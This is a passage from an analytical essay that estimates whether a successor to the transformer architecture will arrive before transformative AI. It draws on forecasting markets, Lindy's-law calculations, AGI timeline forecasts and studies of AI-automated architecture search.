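| Manifold: the Frankle–Rush wager, same date | 64% | April 2026 | 129 |
| Manifold: Barnett's question on the best multimodal model at the end of 2027 | 63% | October 2025 | 10 |
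| Manifold: keeps its dominance in deep learning until 2028 | 85% | April 2026 | 6 |
| Manifold: the first AGI is a transformer | 44% | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Manifold: the first robotic AGI is transformer-like | 31% | February 2026 | 8 |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the questions. The two AGI questions run for decades, which gives rival architectures far more time than a question about 2027 does. The first-AGI question also counts a mostly-Mamba hybrid as a break, while several of the others don't.

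The gap between the first two rows, 92% on Metaculus and 56% on Manifold in August 2025, is harder to explain. The two questions are almost the same, and the wager's looser wording should be slightly easier to satisfy.

Uncertainty about the judging may explain part of it. One trader on the wager asked about hybrids like Jamba and got no definite ruling. Suppose a trader saw a 70% chance that a hybrid would be leading at the deadline, and a 50% chance that the judge would reject it. The trader's fair price would then be 65%, even if they were certain that some descendant of the transformer would win. Forecasters on Metaculus faced the same ambiguity and don't seem to have worried about it.

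They also grew more confident over time. The Metaculus forecast rose from 72% in October 2024, with 13 forecasters, to 90% in February 2025, with 16, and to 98% by November 2025. Some increase was to be expected, because a rival had less time left each month. But if the monthly risk had stayed the same, the forecast would have risen only to about 84% by November.

None of these figures deserves much weight. Traders had exchanged only 371 units of play money in Barnett's market, less than the 1,000 Manifold gives each new user. The first-AGI market fell from 51% to 44% in three weeks. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 94% chance that architectures *derived* from the transformer would lead language modelling the next month. This condition is looser and its date much nearer than in the 2027 question, so its odds should have been higher than that question's 98%. Different people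 answered the two questions, and some of them may not have looked at their forecasts for months.

All of the readings in the table also predate Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Alexander's estimate from Lindy's law

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the next big advance will take, without judging any particular architecture. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last.

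Suppose we have no idea how far through the transformer's reign we are, so that every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The transformer has led for T years. If it has t years left, we are T/(T + t) of the way through. It has t years or less left if we are at least that far through, so

$$P(\text{successor within }t\text{ years})=1-\frac{T}{T+t}=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

With T = 9.5 years, the rule gives a 17% chance of a break within two years, 30% within four and 72% within 24. The chance reaches 25% after a little over three years and 50% after 9.5. The rule also gives a 10% chance that the transformer lasts at least another 85 years.

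Alexander writes that if AGI needs an advance as big as the large language model, there is a 25% chance of getting one within three years, which is about as long as many believers in language models expect to wait for AGI anyway. If it needs an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of one within about five years.

He expects the real wait to be shorter than the rule suggests. Researchers find the easy ideas first, which should slow later progress, but fields also attract more researchers over time, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. But AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will soon be doing some of it.

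The rule uses only one fact about the transformer, its age, so it would give the same answer for a design of the same age that every laboratory was about to drop. In mid-2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule would have given an even chance of a successor by mid-2019 and only about an 11% chance that the transformer would last until now. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute the rule, but a forecast that used any knowledge of the subject would have done better.

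The answer also depends on what counts as a comparable advance. After 1967, the gaps between landmarks on Alexander's own list are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Extrapolating that series would suggest that the next landmark is already due. But he chose the landmarks with hindsight, and the recent ones, such as chain of thought, are much smaller advances than deep learning.

### Timelines, and the time it takes to scale up

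The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

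These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The November update followed a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, which had been very unlikely under the group's model. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

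Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters predicted "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032, with more than 1,800 forecasters on each question. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May, the median expert predicted AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

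A successor also needs time to reach the frontier after its invention. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and that a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could now supply enough computing power quickly. If scaling up takes s years, only inventions made in the first t − s years arrive in time, so the chance falls to (t − s)/(T + t − s).

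| Years from now | Matching forecast | No lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag | 5-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Weakly general AI, Metaculus | 17% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | None | 30% | 24% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | First general AI system, Metaculus | 39% | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| 24 | AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 72% | 71% | 70% | 67% |

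The lag hardly matters if transformative AI is 24 years away, but it decides the result if the wait is only one or two.

Recent history suggests a lag of one or two years between the publication of a new part and its use in a frontier model. Moonshot published Kimi Linear in autumn 2025 and released K3's weights about nine months later. Huginn, the small looped model, came out 19 months before Astra. A design with no attention seems to take longer. Mamba is nearly three years old, and no pure Mamba model has come close to the frontier.

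The zeros in the table understate the chance of a break, because the successor may already exist. A little-noticed 2025 paper might have introduced it, and a company might be scaling it up now. We can allow for this by applying the rule to takeovers instead of inventions. If the transformer's dominance began with GPT-3 in 2020, then T is 6.5, we don't need to add the lag separately, and the chance of a takeover within two years is 24%. Two reasonable ways of applying the rule therefore give estimates from 0% to 24%.

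A break may already have happened without being made public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Companies have already designed some of the models they will release in 2027, and outsiders don't know whether those models use new architectures.

### Why the two dates are not independent

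Transformative AI might require a break from the transformer, so its date may depend on when the break comes. Taking a date for transformative AI and reading off the chance of a break by then ignores this possible dependence.

Let p be the chance that transformers are good enough to reach transformative AI. Let q be the chance that, even if they are, something else replaces them first. If transformers aren't good enough, then any transformative AI that does arrive must come after a break, however long that takes. The chance that a break comes first is therefore

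$$P(\text{break first})=pq+(1-p)$$

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, this is 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.44. More than two-thirds of the total comes from the chance that transformers fall short, and the rest from the chance that a rival overtakes them even though they would have worked.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

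Lindy's law is evidence only about q. Someone who doubts that transformers are sufficient for transformative AI should expect a break from them before it arrives, even if they think new architectures are very rare, because that rarity would only delay transformative AI.

The first-AGI market gives a 44% chance that the first AGI is a transformer, which implies a 56% chance of a break. By the formula, if traders assumed q = 0.2, they must have put p at about 0.55. This roughly agrees with the graded market on Manifold, where nine traders in May 2026 gave a total of 57% to transformers being enough (7%) or remaining key but needing breakthroughs built on top (50%). The other 43% went to another kind of foundation model (5%) or a new paradigm (38%). With so few traders, the agreement could easily be luck.

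Both p and q should change with the timeline. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, we should conclude that designs close to today's had been enough and that there had been little time for a rival to emerge. If it hadn't arrived by 2045, we should be much more doubtful that transformers could lead to it. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 *because* they think language models are a dead end should put the chance of a break first close to 100%, rather than use the 72% in the Lindy table. The 72% suits someone who thinks transformers would work but that regulation or a shortage of chips will hold them back for decades.

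### A separate answer for each level of change

The 0.44 assumes that everyone agrees on what a break is. The five levels of change need different values of p and q.

The changes at levels 1 to 3 may already have happened, in DeepSeek's models, Kimi K3 and, reportedly, Astra. If a model only has to come within a few points of the best one to count, q is already 1 for levels 2 and 3, so pq + (1 − p) equals 1 whatever p is. If the change has to appear in the single best model, we don't know whether it has happened, because the companies that usually build that model don't publish their architectures.

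The next table gives illustrative guesses for the higher levels. In it, p is the chance that transformative AI does not require the change, and q is the chance that developers of the leading models adopt the change before transformative AI arrives even if it is not required.

| Change | p | q | Break first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Text diffusion | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5. No attention-based core | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
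| 5. Weights that keep learning in use | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Hardly anyone argues that transformative AI requires text diffusion, so the chance that frontier AI switches to it first depends almost entirely on whether it catches up commercially. Diffusion models have barely narrowed the gap with frontier models so far, so there's no trend to extrapolate.

The chance of attention-free models is also low, because the transformer's best-known critics mostly don't object to attention. Several do think a model must keep learning after release, so the 0.44 fits continual learning best. Other people will prefer different numbers, but few reasonable ones would make a model without attention as likely as one whose weights keep changing.

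### Can AI find the successor?

AI systems can now search for new architectures with little human help. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language-model agents propose a design, write its code, train it, and analyse the result before the next attempt. The agents worked on improving DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that uses the delta rule, and had about 150 summaries of ideas from 100 papers to draw on.

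The search narrowed the field in stages:

1. The agents ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, using about 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters.
2. The team retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what it calls state-of-the-art results.
3. It then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens.

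The best of the five averaged 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet across 14 tests. Mamba-2, which human researchers designed, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet, so Xu and colleagues describe their gain as nearly three times as large.

That comparison favors the agents' designs, because the agents had used eight of the 14 tests to guide their search. The best design gained 1.5 points on those eight but only 0.25 on the six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, a version of the layer that Alibaba has since used in its Qwen models, scored 0.6 points lower than plain DeltaNet in the same comparison. If the tests can rank those two in the wrong order, a gain of under a point is weak evidence of which design would work best in a large model. The five finalists also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42–99% more memory.

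Few of the ideas were new. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component to its source, and it classed 10.1% of all ideas as original but only 6.6% of those in the 105 best designs. The best designs mostly recombined gates and convolutions. Xu and colleagues consider this sensible in such a specialised field, and it probably is for improving DeltaNet.

The search would also struggle to find a true successor. It drops any design that loses to DeltaNet at 20 million parameters, but the figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an architecture that improves faster with scale could easily start out behind. ASI-Arch also discards any model whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the usual cause is a bug that lets the model see the tokens it should be predicting. This precaution is reasonable, but it would also discard a real breakthrough that lowered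 the loss by that much.

Later systems have widened the search in some ways. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends it to training data and training algorithms, though its architecture work is again on linear attention. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent got a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, to keep the team from getting stuck in a local minimum, a problem Llion Jones also sees among human researchers.

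The team had 80 attempts and trained 63 designs at 150 million parameters. Its best find, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a single vector b to the usual state matrix S. Leaving out the gates, the layer predicts the value for key k as

$$\hat{v}=b+kS$$

When the prediction is wrong, the layer corrects b first and then uses S to fit the remaining error. In a phone book where every number has the same area code, b could hold the area code and S could hold the rest of each number.

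Four agents developed the idea in turn. One added the vector, another worked out what it should represent, and a third changed how the layer scales its corrections. An agent then tried updating the matrix first, which improved text prediction but made retrieval worse, so the fourth agent reversed the order, producing the best version of the run. A team without the different backgrounds found its best design on attempt 22, while the full team was still improving on attempt 68. Liu and colleagues describe only one main run of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference.

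At 1.3 billion parameters, the new layer beat its parent, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every category, but the improvement on synthetic retrieval tasks shrank to 0.4 points, from 4.0 at 150 million parameters. The rules fixed the depth, the width of the vectors and the feed-forward network, so the agents could change only the recurrent layer and were working entirely within level 2. Kimi K3 uses 80 times as many parameters for each token as the largest model in these experiments has in total.

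So far, automated search has found better parts for hybrid architectures but nothing that resembles a successor to the transformer. This could change quickly, because the cost of the search is falling and its agents are improving. But testing a candidate at large scale would still take a lot of computing power.

AI may speed up human researchers before it replaces them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast as before. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times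 this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most useful. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to verify. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Inventing a new architecture would presumably be one of those contributions.

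If research into architectures sped up by a factor of a, then t years would count as a × t years in the Lindy formula. The chance of a successor within two years would rise from 17% to 21% at 1.3 times the current speed, 30% at double speed, and 39% at triple speed.

But faster research also brings transformative AI closer. If the break from the transformer and transformative AI both came sooner in proportion, the break would be no more likely to come first. It would be less likely to come first if scaling up a new design still took a year or two, since AI can't speed up the building of data centres as easily as it speeds up coding.

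A break before transformative AI becomes more likely if an automated researcher arrives well before AI transforms the economy. Suppose the gap is two years, and architecture research runs at five times its old speed throughout. Those two years would equal ten at the old speed, and the chance of someone inventing a successor in that time would be 10/19.5, or 51%, before subtracting any lag. Researchers who study the models' internals would then have to keep up with designs produced by AI systems, probably with help from those same systems.
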